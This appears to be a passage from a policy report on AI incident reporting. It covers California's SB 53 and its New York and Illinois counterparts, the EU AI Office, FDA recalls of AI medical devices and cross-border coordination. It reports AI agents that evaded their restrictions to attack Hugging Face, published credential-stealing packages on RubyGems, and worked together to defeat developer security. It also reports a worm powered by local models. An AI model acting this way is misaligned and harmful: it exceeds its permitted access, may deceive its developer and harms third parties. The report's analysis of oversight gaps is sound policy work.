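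OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, though it may not have been required to. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and keys. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI wants the Office to state clearly that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to cover near misses that reveal a material increase in risk.

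### "Trust but verify" in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to write their own safety rules. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must review it every year and publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing or modifying a model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risks, and can face penalties for breaking its own commitments.

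*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, defends this design as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check what the companies say. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned from a group of experts.

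ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open some basic choices, including which companies the rules should cover and how much detail a framework needs.

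The reporting duty shows how much depends on such choices. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. But California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack may not have met that definition.

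Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has occurred, such as an injury caused by a loss of control. The fourth requires that a model used deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the attack, the agents evaded their restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to deceive OpenAI. An increase in catastrophic risk was even harder to establish, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

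Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong. A government needs the report to find out whether the model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but the law makes the duty to report depend on the answers. The objection is especially strong for opaque models, since even METR's investigators could not establish everything they wanted to know. A reporting duty triggered by an observable event, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would avoid this problem.

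Even when an incident qualifies, the developer only has to report the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The emergency services office can share this with the federal government, but not with other developers that may have the same weakness. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make, as LawAI points out in recommendations on amending SB 53, so a company can limit what it has to disclose by investigating less.

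Evidence from the attack has nevertheless changed policy in California, though it came from what Hugging Face and OpenAI published, not through the reporting system. On 18 September, about nine weeks after the first announcement, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to agents working together to defeat their developers' security. The order requires state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of reportable incidents. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it also revives the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

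California is also adding outside checks. On 9 September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits AB 1405 covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. These audits assess internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. They can confirm that a developer followed its framework, but a developer that does so can still release a dangerous model.

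Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit of the largest developers. It also makes them share the state's costs of administering the law, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. This money could pay for some of the expertise that regulators lack, although a regulator funded by a few companies has to guard against depending on them.

None of these laws covers someone who downloads a model and modifies it at home. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from one machine to the next) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang cite this result in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), which calls for reporting that is independent of the leading developers. The victims of such a worm would notice it even if no developer did,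 so they need somewhere to report it.

LawAI recommends further changes that would help to connect the two stages:

- The state could add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for a new law.
- Developers would have to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it is not publicly known whether the main model in the attack was that large.
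- Developers would have to report near misses and keep the evidence of an incident for five years.
- The state could demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings.

### AI-enabled medical devices

American medical device regulation has the longest record of the three. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, many of them programs that read medical images. Most passed through the equivalence route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This often involves tests on stored images and may not require a trial with new patients.

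Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a manufacturer's future changes in advance. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company must submit a plan that describes the change, how it will test the retrained version, what score that version must reach, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can release any version that meets the plan without applying again. The plan would not cover a version that missed the required score, or one that also looked for tumours.

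After release, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Companies start most recalls themselves. A software recall often means correcting installed copies rather than removing the product, so a fault can be fairly cheap to fix once somebody finds it.

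Branden Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI medical devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without clinical validation.

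The share of AI devices recalled, 6.3 per cent, is lower than the 11.4 per cent that Alexander Everhart and colleagues reported in 2023 for 35,176 devices of all kinds that had passed through the equivalence route between 2003 and 2018. But many of the AI devices were only a few years old, so they had had less time to fail. The early recalls suggest both that the check before release missed faults that appeared quickly in use and that the system after release found and corrected them.

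Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports of malfunctions and injuries for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and over 98 per cent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other devices drew few reports, probably because users seldom recognise a wrong answer from a diagnostic program as a fault worth reporting, particularly if a doctor catches it or the patient would have become ill anyway. It seems less likely that those devices worked almost perfectly.

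The FDA's handling of recalls is the clearest failure of coordination. A manufacturer can claim equivalence to an older device even if that device was later recalled for a serious safety problem. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues found in 2023 that devices based on such a predecessor were more than six times as likely to undergo the most serious kind of recall themselves. Some types of device are more dangerous than others, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a recall is an obvious reason to look harder at the next device that relies on the recalled one, but the equivalence route doesn't automatically require this.

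The agreed change plans are the part most worth copying for AI models, because they settle beforehand which updates need a new check. None of these recall studies compares devices with and without such plans, so it is unclear how well the plans work. The plans suit narrow tasks better than general ones. Doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had a stroke, so the company can set a score that a retrained program must reach, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a retrained language model is still honest with buyers. A plan for the shop's model could cover a new stock file or a larger range of furniture, but a change in how the developer trains the model to respond to buyers should probably require a new review.

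### Coordination across borders

In the Medicare breach, the developer was in one country and the victim in another. The victim's government cannot rely on the developer's home regulator to report such a breach to it, because that regulator may not know about it either. Countries could at least agree on whom a developer must contact, and how soon.

Some legal channels for sharing already exist. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. An American agency could therefore learn from the Commission or an EU country about an incident that an American company had no duty to report under American law. California can share its reports with the federal government and, arguably, with other states.

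SB 53 lets a developer avoid reporting an incident twice by following a federal rule that the state has designated as at least equivalent. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal rule need not require any report to California. The state may therefore know less about the incident than it would have under its own law, unless the federal government passes the report on.

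Public testing institutes could share methods as well as reports. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, as LawAI reports, following a 2024 commitment to support such bodies and build networks between them. Digital regulators have had an international network since 2023. These networks matter most to countries without a leading AI company, which have few other ways to learn about a model's flaws before their citizens use it.

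The rules are becoming more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the American states and abroad, on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Common rules save companies money and make reports easier to compare, but they also carry mistakes from one law to the next. Because the three states share a definition of a critical safety incident, all three had the same gap when the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report went to a European regulator whose rules are worded differently.

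Countries therefore have some reason to agree on report formats and deadlines while reaching their own decisions about safety. Aviation regulators around the world had largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU followed, but the American agency that had certified it did not ground it until the third day.
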